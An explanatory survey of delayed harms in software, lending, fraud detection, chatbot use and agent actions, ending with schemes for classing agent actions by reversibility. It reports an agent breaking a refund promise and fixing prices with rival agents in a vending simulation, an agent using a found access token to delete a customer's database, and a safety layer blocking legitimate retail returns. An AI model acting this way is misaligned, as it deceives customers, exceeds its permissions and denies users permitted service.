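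The study's most important limitation for measuring delay is that ordinary static analysis tools could have found all of these issues on the first day, so the time an issue survives is mostly time in which nobody looked or nobody thought it worth fixing. The study provides little evidence about how long consequences take to appear, because it does not record when, or whether, an issue first did damage.

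### How long flaws last in human-written code

Researchers have studied vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit, for longer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, from the first commit that contributed to the flaw to the last commit that fixed it. Qu (2026) looked at 125,183 bugs of all kinds in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*. Kernel developers often name the commit that caused a bug when they fix it. For JavaScript, one of the languages in the AI study, *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an average of 511 days from earlier work by Bandara and colleagues.

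| Defects | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, all 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| Vulnerabilities, Chromium browser | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| Vulnerabilities, Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| Vulnerabilities, OpenSSL encryption library | 7.1 years | 6.9 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
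| Bugs of all kinds, Linux kernel | 2.1 years | 0.7 years | Qu |
| Vulnerabilities, JavaScript projects | 1.4 years | not given | *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* |

In the Linux kernel, vulnerabilities last more than twice as long as bugs in general. This comparison draws on two studies that used different methods, but a difference in this direction makes sense because ordinary bugs often annoy users, who report them, whereas a vulnerability may have no visible effect until someone exploits it.

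Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws still in the code after t days is

e^(−t/1501).

Under this formula, about 22% of the remaining flaws disappear each year, however old they are. Most of the AI-introduced issues, by contrast, are gone within weeks, probably because a developer can find them by running a tool. Their survival rate is therefore a poor guide to how long AI-written vulnerabilities will last, and most of the code is too new for anyone to know.

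GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks. Developers then take 4.4 weeks to release a fix, an alert goes out 10 weeks later, and projects that apply the fix do so in about a week. The undetected period is 93% of the total, although the report notes that its method probably overstates that period.

One of the bugs Qu describes lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. It began when a developer fixed a deadlock in netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that filters network traffic. The fix introduced a counting error, so that in rare cases the kernel never freed a piece of memory. Eventually this could make the kernel hang while shutting down part of its network system. To trigger the error, someone had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

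These averages leave out undiscovered flaws, which makes trends hard to interpret. Qu reports that developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with 0% for 2010, and calls this real progress. But both percentages count only the bugs known so far. If another 5,000 bugs from 2022 turn up later, on top of the 11,090 already known, the 69% will fall to 48%. The 0% for 2010 is also hard to believe. Kernel developers probably did not yet label their fixes consistently, so bugs that were fixed quickly are missing from the data.

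### Extending someone else's code

Code without defects can still cause problems later if it is so badly organized that the next change takes twice as long. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistance makes code harder to change. They recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, for a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of these solutions to extend without AI.

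AI saved the first group a median of 30.7% of their time. In the second phase, developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. This difference is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval for AI-assisted code runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The researchers found no significant difference in code quality either.

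This null result is evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase and got 75, which gave them a 17% chance of detecting a small effect and a 57% chance of detecting a medium one. About half of all participants took breaks, and for those people the researchers mostly had to rely on self-estimated working times. Participants in the first phase also used AI or not according to their preference, so the code written with AI came from somewhat different kinds of developers than the code written without it.

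The experiment ended in January 2025 and largely predates agents that write whole features by themselves. It also followed the code through only one further change. Borg and colleagues cite a longer-term study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor. Development sped up, but the code became more complex and static analysis tools raised more warnings.

### Agents that must live with their own code

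*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints (196 in total). At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but it gets no record of its earlier reasoning and never sees the tests.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests for new requirements counted, and 66.8% when only the tests for core features counted. Newer models would probably score higher.

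The researchers also measured what they call structural erosion, the tendency to pile new logic into functions that are already complicated. Each function (a named block of code) gets a mass,

mass = C × √L,

where L is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with C above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function with C = 16 and 100 lines, and 20 small ones with C = 2 and 25 lines. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 200 together, so erosion is 160/360, or 44%.

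Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of 473 human-written Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the human projects. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 by copying nearly identical code for each new option.

That comparison is rough because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the human figures come from sampled commits in projects of every size. It also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But across the models they tested, such instructions barely slowed the decline from one checkpoint to the next, and GPT-5.5 passed only 9.2% of checkpoints with them, compared with 14.8% without.

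It is also unclear how much harm the erosion does. Agents got the core features right at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end, but the later specifications may be harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some agents a well-organized program at each checkpoint and see whether they do better. Orlanski and colleagues avoided replacing the agent's code because this would erase the effects they wanted to measure, but it would be valuable in a comparison group. They also describe another 2026 benchmark, EvoClaw, which carries an agent's code forward through 98 milestones and in which pass rates fall from 80% to 38%.

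### Why the tests pass on the first day

In one SlopCodeBench problem, an agent builds a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the program only has to handle Python. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The agent can write Python-specific rules throughout the program or keep all language-specific code in one replaceable part. Both designs can pass every test at the first checkpoint. The difference appears only at the second, when the agent has to rewrite the first design to support the new languages.

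Tests of the first version could not check requirements that did not exist yet. If training ended with that version, the reward would not account for the extra work for later developers, just as it does not account for a late breach.

The netfilter bug, by contrast, stayed hidden because nobody ran a test that reached the rare conditions that trigger it. Such a test could have exposed it in 2006. More thorough testing helps catch bugs of this kind, but detecting poor design requires tests that include later changes.

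Such tests can be quick. GPT-5.5 spent about six minutes on each checkpoint, so a sequence of changes that might take a company a year can be run in less than an hour. How much harm a bad design does depends on how many changes follow, and developers can make those changes as quickly as they like in a test. They can't speed up an attack that depends on what outsiders decide to do.

### AI tools that find old flaws

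AI can also shorten the time that flaws stay hidden. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's model searches for vulnerabilities. The model gets a program's source code in an isolated environment and a short request to find a security flaw. It reads the code, forms a guess, runs the program to check it, and reports either a flaw with a demonstration or that it found none.

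The oldest flaw it had found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anthropic found the flaw in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

Another case, in the video software FFmpeg, began as a harmless mistake. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices, and code from 2003 used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the numbers never clashed. In 2010 a developer reorganized the code, and from then on an attacker could crash the program with a frame of 65,536 slices. Automated testing tools had fed FFmpeg millions of random videos without exposing the flaw. A mistake can thus stay harmless for seven years until a second change makes it dangerous, and such a defect has no single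 start date.

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reported 23,019 candidates in open-source projects alone. The pace of fixes now depends on how quickly people can verify each flaw, tell the maintainers and write a patch, not on how quickly flaws are found.

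Maintainers are patching vulnerabilities much more slowly than Anthropic is disclosing them. By 22 May, the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The number without a known patch had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about three a day over those months, and at that rate the backlog would take almost four years to clear. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic may not hear of every fix.

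Attackers can use the same methods. Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to write programs that exploit vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. It succeeded 181 times, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The researchers expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because developers can search new code before releasing it, but think attackers could gain the advantage first.

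If attackers find flaws sooner, both the detection delay and the consequence delay shrink. A flaw that would once have gone unexploited for a decade might lead to a break-in within months. Correction time then matters much more than it did when 93% of a vulnerability's life passed before disclosure.

By finding old flaws, AI tools will also distort the statistics for a while. Suppose a project normally fixes 100 vulnerabilities a year, with an average age of four years. If AI tools find 100 more with an average age of 12, the average age of the flaws fixed that year doubles to eight years, although the code has become safer. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected a similar rise, followed by a fall, after automated testing spread around 2016, but saw neither in the Linux kernel. A sustained fall in the age of newly found flaws would be better evidence that AI tools are catching them early.

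These searches are most reliable for memory errors, because a checking tool can confirm the error when the program crashes. Bad organization does not cause a crash, and developers usually notice it only when they try to change the program.

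## Delayed effects in finance and in people's lives

Banks and payment companies have long made decisions whose outcomes arrive late, so they have fixed rules for how long to wait. A lender cannot know on the day of a loan whether the borrower will repay, so it chooses a period, classifies borrowers who fall far behind on payments within it as bad, and treats the rest as good.

### How long a loan or a card payment takes to go wrong

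*LendNova* (2026), which describes a model for predicting default on new credit cards, follows each customer for 18 months. A customer defaults if they fall 90 days behind on payments or the lender writes off their debt. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) uses a 12-month period for customers of the Danish lender Nykredit, in line with banking regulations.

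Under the 90-day rule, even a customer who never pays anything takes at least three months to count as a default. Confirming that a customer is good takes longer, because the lender has to wait until the whole observation period ends. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 new cardholders will default within an 18-month period, 15 of them in the first six months. At six months, the lender knows the final outcome for only those 15, so a model trained on the settled cases alone would learn that everybody defaults. If the lender instead counts the other 985 as good, the default rate appears to be 1.5%, a quarter of the true 6%.

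Card fraud surfaces sooner. Cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, and in some cases, such as payments for travel, 540 days, according to the payment processor Adyen's guide *Dispute timeframes*. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that cardholders typically report fraud nearly a month after the transaction, and that some never notice it. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) reports that banks usually learn of fraudulent payments quickly but mostly accept a payment as genuine only after a fixed period without complaint.

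Machine learning researchers call this wait verification latency. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines it as

V = T(y) − T(x),

where T(x) is when a case arrives and T(y) is when its label, the true answer, arrives. If the label never comes, V is infinite.

Verification latency combines consequence delay and detection delay. When someone pays with a stolen card number, the loss is immediate and the cardholder could see the payment that day, so nearly all of the latency is detection delay. A bank can shorten this delay by alerting customers to every payment. With a loan, most of the latency is the time before the borrower misses a payment, which is consequence delay.

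### What the wait costs

Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, measured the effect of delay at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. They built a model like the one the bank uses to accept or refuse transactions, and replayed about 1.1 million transactions from a 5.6-year period. Customers' behaviour changes over time, so the bank has to retrain its model. Labels take about 10 days to arrive, and a new model then goes through 28 days of checks before the bank can use it.

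The researchers scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. The best retraining schedule scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with both delays. The researchers estimate that a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the delays led to roughly 1,100 fewer correct decisions out of some 690,000.

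That loss is small, but retraining brings only a small gain, so ignoring the delays overstated its benefit by up to 39.86%. The study doesn't isolate the effect of missing labels, since 28 of the 38 days are correction time.

The same delays hurt performance far more on a different task, predicting whether the price of electricity would rise or fall. Some retraining schedules did better than leaving the original model unchanged when the wait was 10 days, but none did when it was 38 days.

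A likely reason is that electricity prices change faster than bank customers do. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) expresses this as a ratio,

ρ = Δ/W,

where Δ is the label delay and W is how long the data take to change from one pattern to another. At a ratio of 0.25, the label arrives while the old pattern still largely holds. At 2, the old pattern has gone before the label arrives, so the model learns about a world that no longer exists. A delay of 30 days can therefore be harmless in one business and ruinous in another.

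Delay also limits how much work a firm can safely hand to a program. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tests a system that lets a program decide cases alone only when recent audits support it. In one dataset, with 20% of cases audited, the program could handle 75.3% of the work when labels arrived immediately and 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late.

While a firm waits to learn which transactions were fraudulent, it can monitor incoming transactions for changes, but this misses an important kind of failure. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated waits of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring caught every simulated change in what the transactions looked like. It did not catch a change in which transactions were fraudulent when their appearance stayed the same, and no method based only on appearance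 could. Fraudsters have good reason to cause this kind of change.

### Outcomes that never arrive

If a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone will see. Waiting longer will not reveal the missing outcome, and the same is true when a reviewer blocks an agent's action.

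The gap can hide unfair treatment completely. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines a common test of fairness called equality of opportunity, which checks whether applicants who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 such people, and the bank lends to 80 in one group and 40 in the other. The true difference is 40 percentage points. But the bank sees repayment only among people it lent to, so everyone it can identify as a repayer received a loan. The measured rate is therefore 100% in both groups, however badly the bank treats either of them.

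One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes. The error this adds for each group is roughly

(share of the group refused) × (average prediction error among those refused),

so it is largest for the group that the bank refuses most, which is also the group with the fewest outcomes to learn from.

Another remedy is to approve a few risky applicants at random. If a bank randomly approved 200 applicants it would normally refuse, and 60 defaulted, it could estimate the default rate among such people at 30%, give or take about six percentage points. The bank would still have to wait 18 months for the answer, and both it and the 60 borrowers would bear the cost of the defaults. Random approval is harder to defend when a mistake could injure a stranger, as with bail decisions or an agent's access to a hospital system.

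### A fair rule that lowers credit scores

Even a bank that could see every outcome might choose a rule whose harm appears only later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, gave an early formal proof that this can happen. Their model covers a single round of lending. The mean credit score of a group changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x)·τ(x)·Δ(x).

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in a borrower's score. In the researchers' simulations, repaying a loan raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If the chance of repayment is p, then

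Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above two thirds.

A bank is usually more cautious than that. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it profits only when p is above 80%. A bank that simply maximizes profit therefore lends to people whose scores will rise on average, which raises the group's mean score. A fairness rule can push the bank to lend also to people whose scores will fall on average.

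Suppose the bank serves a large group of 400 people and a small group of 100. One unit of profit is what the bank earns from one repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Average score change | Average profit per loan | Share of large group | Share of small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +63.75 | +0.75 | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | −60 | −2 | 20% | 60% |

Without constraints on its lending, the bank lends only to people with a 95% chance of repaying. They make up 80% of the large group and 20% of the small one. Borrowers in the small group gain an average of 63.75 points, so that group's mean score rises by 0.2 × 63.75 = 12.75 points.

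Now suppose a rule requires equal lending rates, a standard known as demographic parity. The bank's most profitable choice is to lend to 80% of both groups, because cutting its lending to the large group would cost more than the extra defaults in the small one. The small group's mean score then changes by

0.2 × 63.75 + 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.4 × (−60) = −9.75.

An auditor who checked on the day of the decisions would find equal rates and approve, but the scores would fall over the following months as borrowers defaulted. Lending to 40% of the small group would have helped it most, with a gain of 14.25 points, so extra lending is harmful only when there is too much of it.

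The result depends heavily on the bank's costs. If a default cost ten times the profit from a repaid loan, the bank would reduce lending to the large group until it lent to 20% of each group. The small group's score would rise by 12.75 points, as it did without the rule, but 240 good applicants in the large group would no longer get loans.

Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the mean score of Black borrowers when the lender's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when the loss was ten times the profit. Equality of opportunity did not lower the mean score in either case.

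The scores were real, but the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 are assumptions. The model also leaves the scores of refused applicants unchanged. If a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, a rule that makes it lend more to that group is more likely to help the group. The paper proves that a rule can look fair at first and do harm later, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Later researchers have tried to account for delayed effects when choosing a rule. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets the user limit the probability of returning a rule with unfair long-term effects. *FairSense* (2025) simulates how a lending system and its applicants influence each other over time, so developers can look for such effects before launch.

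*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a fairer lending rule can end up costing the lender less, if loans improve the finances of disadvantaged applicants enough to make them better customers next time. But if the lender judges itself by the accuracy of its decisions, its results can also improve when applicants become less creditworthy, because it makes few mistakes when it refuses people who clearly cannot repay.

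### Agents that run a simulated business

Agents can also face late consequences in simulations, where a year passes in hours. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine. It orders stock by email, waits for deliveries, sets prices and collects the cash. Its score is its net worth at the end:

cash in hand + cash in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, but even top models sometimes sold nothing. Some runs failed because of the wait for deliveries, when an agent treated a delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived and tried to stock products it did not yet have.

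Andon Labs, the company behind the test, extended it to a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, which includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. *AutoVend* (2026) lists other business simulations, of a supermarket and of online shops, and *Business Arena* (2026) mentions one of a software company.

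In these tests, actions have delayed effects. An agent that orders too much in March has less cash in April. *AhaBench* (2026), which also simulates a year of vending, adds refunds, phishing messages, machine faults and late deliveries. At each decision, the agent sees the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps. If an effect takes more than eight steps to appear, the agent sees it without any record of the decision that caused it.

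The scoring covers less than the simulation does. *AhaBench* reports profit averaged over time, so an investment that pays off late counts for less than a quick gain of the same size. In *Vending-Bench*, the value of unsold stock is the only part of the score that reflects anything after the final day. The formula doesn't include an angry customer, a lawsuit or a tax inspection the following year.

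In Andon Labs' account of Opus 4.6, the agent promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In a version with competing agents, it arranged with its rivals to fix prices. Both choices raised its balance. Competition authorities might investigate a real company for fixing prices years later, long after it would have won a test like this.

A simulation's designer could add fines and lost customers, but only for consequences somebody has already thought of. The simulations therefore mainly test whether an agent can manage stock and cash through known delays.

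### Loneliness and reliance on chatbots

Effects on people are harder to simulate, so researchers have to wait for them. The studies so far mostly concern chatbots, not agents that act through tools.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one of the largest trials, in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives the scales, including 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for emotional dependence.

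On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they socialized slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. The assigned types of voice and conversation made only small differences. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

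In a British trial with a better comparison group, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some asked for advice on health, work or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About three quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it. After two to three weeks, the advice group's well-being was no better than the control group's. This is reassuring about sudden harm, though a single 20-minute conversation seems unlikely to have much effect either way.

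Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite that trial to argue that AI companies should offer a mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They also describe press reports of users who lost sleep, withdrew from friends and became detached from reality over weeks of conversation. These reports show that serious harm can build up gradually, but not how common it is or whether the same people would have become ill anyway.

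### Loss of skill

Skill can decline within months of an AI tool's introduction. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

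The study covered 1,443 patients and was not a randomized trial, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. If the decline is real, the hospital can see the lower detection rate within months, but a missed adenoma may take ten years to become a cancer.

The design of the tool can affect how well people later perform without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on an exam they then took without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and had no measurable effect on exam scores. The researchers found the ordinary chatbot's harm quickly because they took the chatbot away and tested the students the same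 day, which few employers do with their staff.

### How much a short study can see

Suppose a harm appears at random after an average delay m, with a constant chance each day. A study of length t then sees a share

1 − e^(−t/m)

of the cases that will eventually occur.

| Length of study | Average delay 3 months | Average delay 1 year | Average delay 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 27% | 7% | 3% |
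| 3 months | 63% | 22% | 8% |
| 1 year | 98% | 63% | 28% |

If chatbot use eventually harmed 5% of the 981 people in the four-week trial, it would harm 49 people. If the harm took a year to appear on average, it would have appeared in only about four of them by the end of the trial, and those four would be spread across nine groups.

Gradual effects are just as easy to miss. Suppose an engaging voice raised loneliness steadily, by half a standard deviation over a year, which most psychologists would consider a medium-sized effect. After four weeks the difference would be about 0.04 standard deviations. With 327 people per type of voice, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect was about 0.22, more than five times as large. The trial could therefore find no difference after four weeks even if there would be a substantial one after a year.

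The trend over the first four weeks could also exaggerate the problem, because people may rely heavily on a chatbot while it is new and then lose interest.

A year-long trial would answer more questions, but by the time the results came out, most people would be using a different model. Researchers could get some of the benefit cheaply by contacting the participants of finished trials again after one and two years, though the comparison would be weaker because participants were free to use any chatbot once the trial ended. Follow-up would work better for skills, since a hospital or school can repeat the same test without the AI tool every few months for as long as people use the tool.

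## Sorting agent actions by delay and reversibility

A firm whose agents take thousands of actions a week cannot follow each one for a year. It has to decide which actions need approval, which need a later check and which it can ignore. Researchers have proposed several ways to sort actions, nearly all based on whether someone can undo them. They have paid much less attention to how long an action can be undone, although harm may appear only after that time has passed.

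### Restoring, compensating and disclosing

If an agent rewrites a private file, the owner can restore it exactly by copying back the previous day's version. If the agent books the wrong flight, it can compensate for the mistake by canceling the booking and paying a fee. If it publishes a customer's home address, the firm can delete the post, but anyone who has read the address still knows it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use these differences to define five Reversibility Classes.

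| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent. | Act freely. |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, whoever the agent acts for can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change. | Act, then notify. |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost. | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget. |
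| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access and credentials belong here. | Ask each time. |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect, as with a disclosure. | Never act without explicit authorization. |

Any tool the classifier does not recognize counts as R4. The permanent access key would be R3, so the agent would have had to ask before creating it.

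*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: idempotent (reading a file), reversible (creating a file, which the agent can delete), compensable (booking a ticket) and irreversible (a settled payment). "Idempotent" normally describes an action that has the same effect whether done once or twice, such as deleting a file, but here it means an action that changes nothing. The paper points out that a better planner cannot remove the cost of a compensable action once the agent has taken it. Only better tools, such as a booking service with free cancellation, can do that.

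Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. Before an agent changes anything, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. An irreversible step scores 0, and a compensating step scores

w·(1 − loss),

where w is how confident the person who described the tool is in that description, and the loss is the cost that compensation leaves behind. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.81. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that is below 0.80.

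Kang and colleagues tested this with six models in three kinds of simulated customer service. Task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. In retail, the program often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. For one model in the airline tests, the researchers also tried a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it improved scores by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gain may therefore come from refusing more often rather than from reasoning about reversibility.

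Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* considers reversibility together with the stakes, meaning how serious a failure could be, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Considering all three helps distinguish cancelling a lunch reservation from cancelling a surgery.

These schemes classify an ordinary email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Partnership on AI lists sending communications as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Each view fits some emails, since a correction repairs a message with the wrong meeting time but not one containing somebody's medical record. The agent sends both with the same tool, so a firm that sorts actions by tool alone will either require approval for every email or let some serious disclosures through.

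### Testing the five classes

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0, 21.5% in R4, the highest class, and about 16% in the three classes in between. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4.

Agents use those tools much less often than one would expect from how many there are. Claude judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample to be irreversible, though its standard may have been looser than R4.

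Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings an AI system had proposed. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools (50.7%), and the mismatches were concentrated in the middle of the rating scale.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowers the overall match rate. If the match rates for each class held across all 536 tools, about 74% would match. But the review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class, often because of different assumptions about who might see the change or who could reverse it. This is a practical problem for the scheme because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something and tell people afterwards.

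Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an agent's edit works when somebody else has used the file since. In one test, an agent edited a text file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the second writer's work. A merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the merge program stopped and left the decision to a person.

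The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state. Comparing the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery, even though the new row was lost.

Whether closing a browser tab is reversible depends on the browser. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box, but Safari did not.

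The authors acknowledge several limits to this evidence. One of them did all the rating while seeing AI suggestions. They chose the recovery tests to probe particular claims, so the results do not show how often recovery works in general. They did not test two people writing at the same time or an expired saved copy, and they have no evidence that the classes reduce harm in real use.

### Adding time

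Whether a deletion can be undone can depend on how it is requested. On the hosting service Railway, customers who deleted stored data through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. According to Abdelwahab, on the company's blog, an agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to delete a customer's database programmatically. Railway recovered the data anyway and now holds all deletions for 48 hours. The customer was PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

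Whether 48 hours is long enough depends on how soon somebody misses the data. The following rule is a synthesis that none of these schemes contains. If U is the undo window, the period after an action during which its effect can still be reversed, people who wait for the harm to appear can undo the action only if

C + D + R < U,

where C, D and R are the consequence delay, detection delay and correction time. Staff would miss a live database within minutes, so a 48-hour window is usually ample. An archive that nobody opens for two months would be long gone.

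Delays vary, so the rule really gives a probability. Suppose people need a deleted file after 60 days on average, with a constant chance each day, and that restoring it takes one day. The share of such files they can recover is

1 − e^(−(U − 1)/60).

With a 48-hour window, under 2% of the files can be recovered, rising to 38% with a 30-day window and 77% with a 90-day window. Recovering 95% would take a window of about 181 days.

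Some undo windows close gradually. If there is a 5% chance each day that a colleague edits a shared file, the chance that restoring the old copy would not erase a colleague's edits falls to 49% after two weeks and 21% after 30 days. A merge can extend the window, but only while the edits do not overlap.

If the harm itself is permanent, the undo window closes when the harm happens, so U cannot be longer than C and waiting always fails. The abuse of the access key was like this, because nobody could make the outsider return the copied records. But the key itself could be revoked at any time in the 245 days before the abuse. If a check finds an action s days after it happened, the condition becomes

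s + R < U.

A weekly check for permanent keys, followed by two days to revoke one, takes at most nine days.

Existing schemes record little about timing. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a tool's record has an optional field for how long an action can be undone, and a deployment that relies on saved copies must declare how long it keeps them. However, the class definitions do not mention time, and there is no field for how long a mistake takes to show. Zhai and colleagues also leave time out of their definitions, but they ran a simulation that varied when a correction arrived. Later corrections required more compensation, and once the agent had taken every compensable and irreversible step, even starting again barely improved the result. The simulation covered delays of steps within one task, not delays of months.

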